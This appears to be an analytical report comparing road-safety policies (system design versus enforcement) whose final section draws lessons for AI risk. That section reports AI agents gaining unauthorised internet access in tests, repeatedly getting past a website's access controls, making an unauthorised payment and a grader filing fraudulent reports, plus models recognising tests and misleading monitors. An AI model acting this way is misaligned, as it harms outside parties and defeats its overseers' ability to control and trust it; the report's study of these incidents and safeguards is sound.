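More than half of Helsinki's streets now have a 30 km/h limit. The city also narrowed roads, added speed cameras and invested in public transport and in paths for walking and cycling. Oslo removed hundreds of parking spaces from its centre, lowered speed limits, built cycle lanes and restricted cars around some schools. No study of either city separates the effects of these measures from those of safer cars and the other causes of the national decline.

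Chance matters a lot when the numbers are this small. If a city averages *m* deaths a year and they occur independently, the probability of a year with none is e^(−m). With an average of three deaths, that is 5%, and the probability of at most one death is 20%. Over ten years, such a city has a 40% chance of at least one calendar year without a death, and a higher chance if any run of 12 months counts. Helsinki's record therefore doesn't show that the city has eliminated the risk, and a few deaths the following year would not mean its policy had stopped working.

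Chance cannot explain the gap between these cities and American cities of similar size. The American figures in the table are yearly averages for 2018–2022, calculated from data reported by Schneider and colleagues.

| City | Residents | Deaths per year | Early Vision Zero adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo (2019 only) | 680,000 | 1 | Not in the American study |
| Boston | 676,000 | 21 | Yes |
| Washington | 690,000 | 33 | Yes |
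| Denver | 716,000 | 63 | Yes |
| Memphis | 633,000 | 187 | No |

If Oslo's true average were 21 deaths a year, as in Boston, a year with no more than one death would be practically impossible. But Boston might not match Oslo by copying its street designs, because Oslo's residents can make more of their journeys without a car, and Norway as a whole has far fewer road deaths per person than the United States. The range among the American cities is also much wider than any measured effect of Vision Zero, which suggests that density, income and dependence on cars matter more than whether a city made a pledge.

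### What poorer countries lack

Roads are far more dangerous in the three African countries in Nævestad and colleagues' 2026 study. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that in 2021 there were 15 road deaths per million people in Norway, 21 in Sweden and 34 in the Netherlands, compared with 158 in Tanzania, 171 in Zambia and 259 in Ghana.

Road deaths in Tanzania are difficult to count, and the WHO's estimate is seven times the official figure. Participants in the study said that accident records were often on paper and did not show where crashes had happened, so engineers can't use them to find the most dangerous roads. Corruption weakens the statistics as well as enforcement, because some drivers whose licence or vehicle is not in order pay the police to ignore a crash. Others settle with the other driver.

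Poor records can make a successful policy look like a failure. A country that has 10,000 road deaths a year but records only one in seven would report about 1,430. If it then cut deaths by a quarter, to 7,500, and improved its system to record two in seven, the official total would rise by 50%, to about 2,140.

Tanzania also had no single agency in charge of road safety. In Ghana, several agencies had duties but no dedicated budgets, and one participant said they treated road safety as a "stepchild", to be funded if money was left over. A Ghanaian participant wanted the country to set its own targets because it could not afford to meet the UN's. A Tanzanian participant said that plans disappear when the politician behind them leaves, but participants in the European countries thought their institutions were so strong that individual politicians could hardly change them.

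The Swedish measures would also need adapting. Motorcyclists and pedestrians make up nearly two-thirds of people killed on Ghana's roads, and median barriers on main roads would do little for many of them. In Zambia, people push wheelbarrows of vegetables to market along fast roads with no separate path. Street vendors sell to drivers stuck in traffic, sometimes on roads with fairly high speed limits. The government tried to move the vendors elsewhere, but they returned to the road, where they could make a living.

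## Comparing system design with enforcement and education

New Zealand's government dropped Road to Zero in 2023 and turned to policing instead. Police can begin extra checks within weeks, while Sweden needed 13 years to put median barriers on its first 2,000 km or so of road. But a quick start is worth less if drivers soon go back to their old habits, so how long each effect lasts matters as well as how large it is.

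### Speed cameras

*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a review by the international health research network Cochrane, covers 35 studies. Of these, 28 measured crashes, and all 28 found fewer after cameras were installed. Fatal and serious crashes near the cameras fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate quality at best and did not calculate an average because the methods and results varied too much.

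The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises a meta-analysis of 51 studies in which speed cameras reduced average speed by 7%, injury collisions by 18% and severe or fatal collisions by 21%. These figures are believable because the drop in speed is large enough to account for the fall in injury collisions. With an exponent of 3.9, the power model predicts that a 7% drop in speed will prevent about 25% of injury collisions, compared with the 18% found in the studies.

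Høye (2014), in *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, estimated that speed cameras reduced all crashes by 20% and fatal crashes by 51%. She warns that regression to the mean may have inflated the second figure, since authorities often put cameras where people have recently died.

Drivers can brake for a single camera and then speed up again, which researchers call kangaroo driving. Section control prevents this by using two cameras to measure a car's average speed between them. Høye estimated from only four studies that it reduced the number of people killed or seriously injured by 56%. Her later paper on 14 Norwegian sites, *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control*, corrected for regression to the mean and found a reduction of 49–54%. On Sweden's 2+1 roads with barriers and a 90 km/h limit, the reduction was 63%, so good enforcement can come close to one of the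 most effective road designs.

The effect of cameras does not seem to wear off. In the longer studies that Cochrane reviewed, the reductions held steady or grew. But the benefit shrinks with distance from the camera, so a country needs a great many cameras to slow traffic everywhere.

### Breath tests and penalties

At a random breath-testing checkpoint, police test drivers whether or not they show signs of drinking. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 systematic reviews of road safety measures. One, covering 40 studies, found that drink-driving checkpoints reduced crashes by 17%, or 14% after correction for publication bias. Fisa and colleagues rated that review as low quality, but several others also found that checkpoints work.

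Theofilatos, Dragomanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Identification and Safety Effects of Road User Related Measures*, also rate checkpoints as effective. Checkpoints deter people who expect to meet one, so the effect probably depends on the police continuing to test. The alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, reduced repeat offending among convicted drink-drivers by 75% while it was in the car. The improvement in behaviour largely disappeared after the device was removed, when the reduction was only 7% and not statistically significant.

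Penalty points are meant to deter repeat offenders, who lose their licence if they break the rules too often. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, pooled studies from around the world and found that crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15–20% at first, but that the effect wore off in less than 18 months. They attribute this to a lack of police checks to back up the new rules. According to SWOV, the effect was largest and lasted longest in countries where the roads had been relatively dangerous.

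A newer meta-analysis is more favourable. *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety* (Alonso, Faus and colleagues, 2025) estimates that points systems reduce deaths by 10% and other injuries by 9%, and recommends that more countries adopt them. The Aleatica Foundation funded the work and employs one of its authors. The estimate is compatible with the earlier finding, because a measure that works well for a year and then fades can still be beneficial on average.

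Higher fines reduce violations only up to a point. In a meta-analysis described by Theofilatos and colleagues, raising fines by 50–100% was associated with 15% fewer violations. Smaller increases had no effect, and increases of more than 100% were associated with 4% more violations. Many of the studies had not properly controlled for other changes, so this is weak evidence that very high fines backfire.

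### Publicity and driver training

Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa's *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents* combined 67 studies and found that campaigns reduced accidents by 9% (margin 6–12%). But many campaigns come with extra policing. Vaa, Assum and colleagues (2004) found that campaigns using only television, radio and newspapers had no effect on accidents, and that police enforcement helped to explain the effects of other campaigns. Extra policing therefore probably caused much of the 9% reduction. SWOV likewise concludes that campaigns teach people the rules but rarely reduce accidents by themselves.

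Vaa and colleagues also found that accidents were 9% lower during campaigns and about 15% lower after they ended. Perhaps the campaigns took time to change people's behaviour. But if governments tend to launch campaigns after years with unusually many accidents, regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

Some of the best evidence concerns driver training, and it is discouraging. Fisa and colleagues describe a review of 24 randomised trials of training for licensed drivers, which found no reduction in crashes or injuries. Three randomised trials of driving lessons in schools found no benefit either. The lessons led teenagers to get their licences earlier, which may have increased the number who crashed.

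Graduated licensing has done better. It bars new drivers from risky situations, such as driving at night or with several friends in the car, until they have more experience. Most studies that Theofilatos and colleagues examined found fewer crashes among drivers aged 16 and 17, though results for those aged 18 to 20 were less consistent. Keeping new drivers out of situations they handle badly is closer to system design than to teaching.

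### How the measures compare

The table sets these results beside the main design measures. The effects apply to the roads, drivers or vehicles that each measure covers.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Evidence | Does the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | 21% fewer severe or fatal collisions | 51 studies; moderate quality at best in Cochrane's review | Yes, while cameras operate |
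| Section control | 56% fewer killed or seriously injured | Four studies, supported by a later Norwegian one | Probably, while it operates |
| Breath-test checkpoints | 14–17% fewer crashes | 40 studies; low-quality review | Probably only while testing continues |
| Penalty points | 15–20% fewer casualties at first | 24 estimates from several countries | Gone in under 18 months |
| Publicity campaigns | 9% fewer accidents, often with extra policing | 67 studies; moderate-quality review | Unclear |
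| Training licensed drivers | No reduction found | 24 randomised trials | No effect to last |
| Roundabouts | 65% fewer fatal crashes | 44 studies | Yes |
| 2+1 road with barrier, 90 km/h | 63% fewer killed or seriously injured | Swedish evaluation | Yes |
| Electronic stability control | 49% fewer single-vehicle crashes | Eight studies | Yes |

Most enforcement measures can work within weeks or months. A roundabout or barrier works as soon as it opens, but building enough of them takes years. Stability control takes even longer to reach all drivers.

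The design measures have larger effects, but each one protects only the places or cars that have it. Penalty points apply to every driver in the country from the first day. Suppose a country has 300 road deaths a year and chooses between three programmes:

- Penalty points prevent 17% of all deaths for 18 months and then stop working.
- Cameras on roads with 20% of the deaths prevent 21% of those deaths every year.
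- Barriers go up over ten years on roads with 10% of the deaths, and prevent 77% of deaths wherever they are in place.

| Total deaths prevented after | Penalty points | Cameras | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 77 | 25 | 7 |
| 10 years | 77 | 126 | 127 |
| 30 years | 77 | 378 | 589 |

Penalty points would give a minister the best results before the next election, but they save the fewest lives in the long run. Cameras do well in both the short and long term, as long as later governments keep paying for them. This ranking would change under different assumptions, for instance if cameras covered more roads.

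### France's cameras

In July 2002 President Jacques Chirac made road safety a national priority. France introduced tougher penalties and, in late October 2003, switched on its first automatic speed cameras. It had roughly 1,000 of them by the end of 2005. Road deaths fell 31%, from 7,655 in 2002 to 5,318 in 2005.

More than two-thirds of that fall came in 2003, before most drivers could have passed an automatic camera. Deaths that year were 21% lower than in 2002. Publicity, tougher penalties and the expectation of cameras had apparently changed how people drove. Average speeds fell by about 5 km/h between 2002 and 2005. The exponential model predicts 33% fewer deaths from a reduction of that size, so slower driving could explain nearly all of the decline in deaths.

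Carnis and Blais (2013), in *An assessment of the safety effects of the French speed camera program*, used the trend before the cameras to estimate what would have happened without them. They associated the programme with a 21% fall in deaths per vehicle and an initial 26% fall in injuries per vehicle, though the effect on injuries faded. The method accounts for the existing trend, but it can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of other measures France introduced at about the same time.

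Cameras also need continued public acceptance. Protesters had damaged or destroyed about 60% of France's fixed cameras by January 2019, according to the interior minister. Roundabouts are harder to disable, though drivers may dislike them just as much.

### Spain's penalty points

Spain introduced penalty points in July 2006. Its road deaths fell 30%, from 4,442 in 2005 to 3,100 in 2008, almost exactly the reduction France had achieved in its first three years.

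Road deaths in Spain were already falling before the country introduced penalty points for drivers. They fell by 9.3% a year between 2003 and 2005, and by 7.2% a year over the next two years, when the points system began. The steepest fall, 19%, came in 2008, by which time Spain had made serious speeding a crime and a deep recession was beginning.

Castillo-Manzano, Castro-Nuño and Pedregal (2010) allowed for the earlier trend and the state of the economy, and estimated that penalty points reduced highway deaths by 12.6%. They estimated that this effect would take at least two years to disappear, while the effect on injuries was gone within a year. Penalty points therefore probably saved many lives in Spain, but they explain less than half of the 30% fall.

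Murcia Today reports that RACE, a Spanish motoring club that backed the points licence from the start, attributes the licence's success to a combination of education, continued training and safer roads and vehicles.

### Yearly rates of decline

The table applies the method used for Sweden's record to national death totals. Each percentage is an average yearly change.

| Country | Deaths in 2002 | Deaths in 2019 | 2002–2005 | 2005–2010 | 2010–2019 | 2002–2019 |
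|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7,655 | 3,244 | −11.4% | −5.6% | −2.3% | −4.9% |
| Spain | 5,347 | 1,755 | −6.0% | −11.0% | −3.8% | −6.3% |
| Sweden | 560 | 221 | −7.7% | −9.6% | −2.0% | −5.3% |
| Norway | 310 | 108 | −10.3% | −1.5% | −7.0% | −6.0% |
| Netherlands | 1,066 | 661 | −8.5% | −4.8% | +0.4% | −2.8% |

France had the fastest decline of the five countries while its camera programme was new, and Spain had the fastest in the years around the introduction of its penalty points. Progress then slowed sharply in both countries, but it also slowed in Sweden and the Netherlands.

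Over the whole period, the type of policy makes no visible difference. Spain and Norway did best, although they are known for opposite types of policy, and the Netherlands did worst despite having the oldest Safe System programme. Sweden's recorded decline is slightly too large because its counting rules changed. If its comparable total for 2002 was about 500, deaths fell by 4.7% a year, a little more slowly than in France.

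The choice of years affects the smaller countries most. Norway had unusually few deaths in 2005, which makes its first period look better and its second look worse. Its deaths fell by 4.9% a year over 2002 to 2010 as a whole.

France and Spain also had more easy improvements left to make, such as getting drivers to obey the law. Both had about 130 road deaths per million people in 2002, roughly twice as many as Sweden. Enforcement brought France's rate down quickly, but in 2019 it was still about 50, compared with 22 in Sweden.

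### Britain's different mix

Britain reached a very low death rate before any country had much experience with Vision Zero. *SUNflower* (Koornstra, Lynam and colleagues, 2002) compared Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, then the three safest countries in the European Union. Britain had 7.28 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, compared with 8.44 in Sweden and 8.48 in the Netherlands, a small but statistically significant difference.

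All three countries had worked on vehicles, roads and road users for decades and concentrated on similar problems, but they differed in the details. Britain had the fewest kilometres of motorway per person and the busiest main roads, but it used more roundabouts, and traffic on its main roads between towns was slower. Koornstra and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain why car occupants were safest in Britain. British pedestrians and motorcyclists, however, had the highest risk.

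The comparison shows that a country could become one of the safest in the world without Vision Zero. It does not show that policing works as well as design, because roundabouts are an effective design measure. It also provides little evidence about Vision Zero's results, because Sweden had adopted the policy only a few years earlier and had barely started building barriers.

### The 53-country comparison

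A much larger comparison seems to favour the Safe System approach. For *Sustainable & Safe*, the World Resources Institute analysed road deaths in 53 countries between 1994 and 2015. It concluded that countries with a Safe System approach had the lowest death rates and the largest falls in deaths.

The result depends on which countries count as having the approach, and the institute's account gives no rule for deciding. Its chart plots each country's fall in deaths against its 2015 death rate and highlights the "top performing countries", a label based on results rather than policies. Analysts who look for a Safe System policy only among the best performers will find some, but they may overlook countries that had the policy and did badly.

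Spain shows how much the classification matters. The institute counts it as a Safe System country and cites its fall of more than 60% as evidence. But penalty points and tougher policing were a large part of what Spain did in those years, so it could equally count as a success for enforcement.

The analysis also starts in 1994, three years before Sweden adopted Vision Zero. Over the period, road deaths fell by 55% in Sweden, compared with about 53% in Britain and about 62% in France, neither of which had a national Vision Zero policy.

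The published comparison describes no adjustment for income, traffic growth or the state of the roads in 1994. Rich countries with capable road agencies tend to have fewer deaths and are better able to carry out a demanding safety policy. Sweden and the Netherlands were already among the safest countries when they adopted their policies, so their low death rates in 2015 are little evidence of what the policy added. A better test would compare each country's rate of decline in deaths before and after it changed its policy. Sweden's long-run rate of decline hardly changed.

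The report also cites American states such as Minnesota, which adopted a programme called Toward Zero Deaths in 2003. Road deaths there fell by 40.5% over ten years, compared with about 23% in the United States as a whole. The gap is substantial, but Minnesota's programme combined road engineering with policing, education and emergency care, so the comparison doesn't show which of these reduced deaths.

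### When better roads did not save lives

In *Traffic fatalities and injuries: the effect of changes in infrastructure and other trends* (2003), the transport researcher Robert Noland compared all 50 American states from 1984 to 1997, using a regression that allowed for lasting differences between states. He found that changes in the number of lanes, their width and the mix of road types had not reduced deaths, and some seemed to have increased them. He credited the national fall in deaths mainly to seat belts, less drinking, an ageing population and better medical care.

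Noland largely measured improvements that let a road carry more traffic, and did not test median barriers or roundabouts. Drivers tend to go faster on wide, straight roads. Suppose wider lanes would prevent 10% of deaths if speeds stayed the same, but traffic goes 2 km/h faster. The exponential model predicts 17% more deaths from the higher speed, for a net increase of about 5% (0.90 × 1.17 = 1.05).

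Statewide figures may also hide benefits in particular places. If a state improves the roads where traffic and danger are growing fastest, deaths may rise even though the work helped. Studies of individual barriers and roundabouts avoid much of this problem and find large benefits. Noland's result is best taken to mean that newer or wider roads are not necessarily safer, which is consistent with the Dutch idea of self-explaining roads.

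### Enforcement inside the Safe System

Sweden combines road design with enforcement. It has more than 2,000 speed cameras, mostly on rural roads without a median barrier. Signs warn drivers in advance, and the cameras are not always switched on, because they are meant to slow traffic along the whole stretch rather than catch as many people as possible. Trafikverket estimates that the cameras save about 20 lives a year. That is more than the 6 to 17 credited to the new speed limits of 2008 and 2009, but fewer than the 50 credited to barriers.

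Speed cameras fit the Swedish rule that designers must take further steps when road users fail to follow the rules, and they are often the cheapest measure. According to the International Transport Forum, inappropriate speed causes 20–30% of fatal crashes. The European Commission (2018) calls speed management central to the Safe System approach and treats cameras and police checks as part of it.

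France, the best-known example of enforcement, has also built tens of thousands of roundabouts, and its cars became safer. No country has tried either policing or design alone for long enough to allow a clean comparison.

The two approaches still differ in how governments respond when enforcement fails. A government that relies on drivers to obey will usually raise the fine or run another campaign. Under Vision Zero, it should also ask whether a different road or car would have made the offence less deadly. Seat-belt reminders and alcohol interlocks came from this thinking, and they work on people publicity did not persuade.

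### Which approach was faster

System design does not cut deaths faster than enforcement in the first few years. Deaths fell by 31% in France and 30% in Spain within three years, though enforcement was not the only cause. In Sweden, deaths rose in the three years after parliament adopted Vision Zero. Sweden had built very little by then, but such delays are one drawback of a policy that depends on construction.

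National figures covering 15 years or more do not show that either approach works better. The long-term case for design rests on individual measures such as barriers and roundabouts, which prevent a larger share of deaths where they are built and keep doing so without police or working cameras. A country that builds enough of them is therefore likely to end up with fewer deaths than one that relies on policing alone, but no national comparison has yet shown this.

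A government can act before it has the answer. It can put section control on a dangerous undivided road this year and save lives while engineers plan the barrier.

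## What the road record implies for reducing AI risk

When an AI model does damage, its developer can try to correct the model's behaviour or can limit how much harm that behaviour can do. Road authorities faced a similar choice between training drivers and installing barriers. The choice matters most for AI where the harm could be catastrophic, such as mass deaths or people permanently losing control of AI systems.

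Hardly anyone has proposed a Vision Zero for AI. The closest work is in system safety, a field that has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the work of Nancy Leveson, the field's pioneer. *Vision Zero: on a Provable Method for Eliminating Roadway Accidents without Compromising Traffic Throughput* (2019) applies the Swedish goal only to driver-assistance software in cars. Aarts expects a public debate about what risk is acceptable from automated transport. Any parallel with AI models in general is therefore an inference from road policy, and nobody seems to have defended it in detail.

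### A zero goal for catastrophic harm

Applied to AI, Vision Zero would mean that no level of catastrophic risk is good enough. A developer could still run a model that carried some risk, but would have to keep working to reduce that risk.

Developers currently estimate the risk and judge whether it is low. A prominent example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models. One of its subjects is misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Under a zero goal, Anthropic would owe the public a plan for lowering the rating again, even though "low" sounds reassuring.

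The Swedish rule that traffic may go no faster than safety allows also suggests that an AI developer should slow down if it can't show its next model is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to do this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. But a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it wants.

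### Who counts as the designer

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed such incidents on the misconfiguration and did not accept them as evidence of misaligned goals.

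A road safety reformer would explain a crash that way. After the E4 crash, Tingvall blamed the concrete foundation, not the driver who hit it. But the road authority did not make the driver, whereas an AI developer makes the model and often much of its surroundings. The model's behaviour and the faulty test are both design failures, so blaming one does not excuse the other.

American states have begun to give AI developers formal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois passed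 a similar law in July 2026. It is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These are mainly duties to disclose and to let others check. They do not go as far as the Swedish duty to take further measures after a failure, though Sweden never made that a general legal duty. The American laws burden a few well-organised companies to benefit a scattered public, so they did at least overcome the political obstacle that Belin and Tillgren described.

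New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, counts anyone whose work influences road safety as a system designer. An equally broad definition for AI would cover outside testers and cloud companies as well as developers. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows why such a broad definition could cause problems. The institute deliberately enabled internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. It took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

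The institute could blame the model, and Anthropic could blame the open connection. Critics see the same weakness in "shared responsibility" for roads. A Swedish-style rule would have to name the party that must act next.

### Limiting what one error can do

The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Cutting the connection works like a median barrier, in that the model may still misbehave but the damage stays inside the test.

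Designers of AI safeguards have a harder problem than designers of road barriers, because they have to plan for persistence as well as mistakes. A driver who drifts into a cable barrier isn't looking for a gap in it. But when a government website blocked a data request from one of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools), the agent kept trying until it got past the access controls, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

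They also have to make sure their layers of protection fail for different reasons. OpenAI used another model to grade the hospital-data agent's work, and that grader did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In October 2026, a different automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second safeguard misses half of what the first misses, 5% get through. Two models used as safeguards may well miss the same actions if their training was similar, so a developer can't assume that only 1% will get through.

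Anthropic uses both blocking safeguards, such as sandboxes that confine a model, and monitoring that reviews the model's activity afterwards. Like a fast ambulance, monitoring can reduce the harm from a data leak or a damaged file, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

### Interim targets and early indicators

Sweden set limits on road deaths for particular years. Nobody can count deaths from AI catastrophes that have not happened, so an interim target for AI would have to use something developers can measure today.

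The time a developer takes to notice an incident is a promising candidate for an interim target. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 incidents involving its agents, most of them from May or June, and it had typically taken months to discover or disclose them. On 26 June, for example, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found during a test, which OpenAI discovered in September. A 72-hour reporting deadline does little good if the developer takes two months to notice the incident. A hypothetical target might require developers to find 90% of serious incidents within a week by the end of 2028. No government or company appears to have adopted a target like this.

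The number of published incidents is a poor indicator of AI risk by itself. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, so it will probably find more incidents even if its models behave no worse. Similarly, a country that improves its crash records can appear to have more deaths.

Incident counts should also be divided by a measure of exposure, as road deaths are divided by vehicle-kilometres. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three serious cases, or one in 47,000. The British test had nine in 43, a rate nearly 10,000 times as high, but the tests used different models, tasks and definitions of an incident. A regulator could not learn from either rate how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

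METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to record severity as well. In a June 2026 progress report, it charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was (METR, 2026). A month later, METR set out the questions that outside investigators of such an incident should answer and the access they might need. Investigating individual cases can reveal more than counting them. Strandroth's study of individual Swedish crashes, for example, identified the measures that would have saved particular people.

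The harder problem is linking any indicator of AI risk to catastrophe. Road safety researchers know roughly how many more deaths to expect when average speed rises by 1 km/h. But Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Similarly, a low number of road deaths that is due mainly to slow cars offers little reassurance if next year's cars are faster.

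Outsiders also see less of the evidence on AI risk than on Swedish road safety, where the indicators are reviewed publicly every year. Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review but made no cuts to it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

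### What growth–risk models need from roads

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. Real spending would only reduce the risk, and the amount worth paying depends heavily on the size of the reduction.

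Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He starts from a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that no amount of money can remove half of it. He also assumes that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest.

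On those assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, without counting future generations. It falls to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the removable risk, and to 12.5% if it would eliminate 80%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or the money achieved little. Jones chose the effectiveness values rather than estimating them from data.

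### A worked example

A simpler model shows why effectiveness matters so much. Let p be the risk of catastrophe without any safety spending, L the loss if it happens, and s the amount spent. Each extra euro removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, set by a:

total cost = s + L × p·e^(−as)

Another euro is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a euro. Spending should therefore stop where a·p·L·e^(−as) = 1, which gives

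best spending = ln(apL) ÷ a

This holds when apL is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first euro prevents less than a euro of loss, and the best spending is zero. At the best level of spending, the remaining risk is 1 ÷ (aL), which is never zero.

In a hypothetical case, the risk is 1% and the loss is €100 trillion, so the expected loss is €1,000 billion. The table shows how the answer changes with *a*, measured per €1 billion.

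| a | Cut in risk from the first €100 billion | Best spending | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5% | €0 | 1% |
| 0.002 | 18% | €347 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 39% | €322 billion | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 63% | €230 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 99% | €78 billion | 0.02% |

As spending becomes more effective, the best amount to spend rises and then falls, as it does in Jones's results. This is because there is no point in spending money that has little effect, while a small sum is enough if spending is very effective. In this model, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

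In this example, underestimating a costs more than overestimating it. If a government spends nothing because it thinks safety work is nearly useless (a = 0.0005), when a is really 0.01, its total cost is €1,000 billion. The best level of spending would bring that down to €330 billion, so the mistake costs €670 billion. If the government instead spends €230 billion because it thinks a is 0.01, when a is really 0.0005, it loses about €121 billion. With these numbers, a government that doesn't know a does better to spend a substantial amount than to wait for certainty.

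### Why road estimates pin down effectiveness poorly

Sweden's barriers provide an example of how to estimate *a*. They cost about £1.2 billion and prevent about 50 deaths a year, so without them Sweden would have had about 253 deaths in 2025 instead of 203. This puts *a* at about 0.18 per £1 billion, so each £1 billion prevented roughly 17% of the deaths that would otherwise have remained.

The figure doesn't apply to the next billion spent on barriers, because Sweden has already rebuilt many of its widest and most dangerous roads. It is even less relevant to AI, where the money would buy research, monitoring and computer security.

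A benefit–cost ratio, such as the Dutch four to one, is no easier to transfer, because the same ratio can be consistent with values of a that differ by a factor of three. Suppose €100 billion of AI safety spending also returned four times its cost. If the expected loss was €1,000 billion, the spending removed 40% of the risk and a is about 0.005. If the expected loss was €500 billion, it removed 80% and a is about 0.016.

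Estimates for whole road policies are even less precise. Elvik and Høye left about two-fifths of Norway's decline unexplained, and AI safety has no comparable records.

Road research does support the more general inference that safety measures differ enormously in how much they achieve, as driver training and median barriers do. If AI safety measures differ as much, a single value of a hides the most important decision, which is what measures to fund. In that case, some of the early money should go to finding out which measures work.

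### Where the analogy is weak

Road authorities have many deaths to learn from. New barriers and speed limits show their effect within a few years, and an authority can correct a bad choice. An AI catastrophe might have no precedent and might leave no chance to correct the mistakes that led to it.

A period without incidents is also weak evidence about rare events. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence that the risk was very low partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against frequent problems, but a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each week would still have about a 90% chance of going ten weeks without one.

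Tingvall and Haworth could also derive their speed limits from what a human body can survive. No one knows the corresponding limit for AI, such as how much capability and access a model can have before its errors become unsurvivable. Developers set capability thresholds instead, but these are hard to apply. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

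Roads also change slowly. Engineers could spend a decade installing barriers because cars in 2010 crashed in much the same ways as cars in 2000. AI models change faster. When OpenAI published the June cryptocurrency payment incident in October, it had already replaced the family of models involved with a new flagship. A safety measure that takes ten years to build, or a test that takes a year to validate, may come too late for the AI systems it was meant for.

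The last difference is in how reliably behaviour can be monitored. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This worry resembles kangaroo driving, in which drivers slow down for speed cameras and then speed up again. The nearest equivalent of section control, which measures average speed over a stretch of road, would be to monitor ordinary use as closely as tests. But a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor in a way that a car's average speed cannot.

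### Irreversibility as a reason to aim for zero

One practical advantage of cost–benefit analysis is that a society can set a price, see what happens and adjust. A country that tolerates 200 road deaths a year can change its policy later and prevent further deaths. This advantage disappears when the risk is extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because no one could revise the policy afterwards.

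Small yearly risks also add up. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 10% over a century, and a 1% chance amounts to 63%. A yearly risk that regulators would rate as low could therefore be intolerable if it never fell, so keeping the total small requires a goal of driving the yearly risk towards zero.

Economic models partly support a target of zero risk. Growiec and Prettner find that, in their baseline case, a society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. In the worked example, a loss ten times as large raises optimal spending from €230 billion to €461 billion at a = 0.01 and cuts the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. The optimal remaining risk keeps falling as the loss grows, but it never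 reaches zero.

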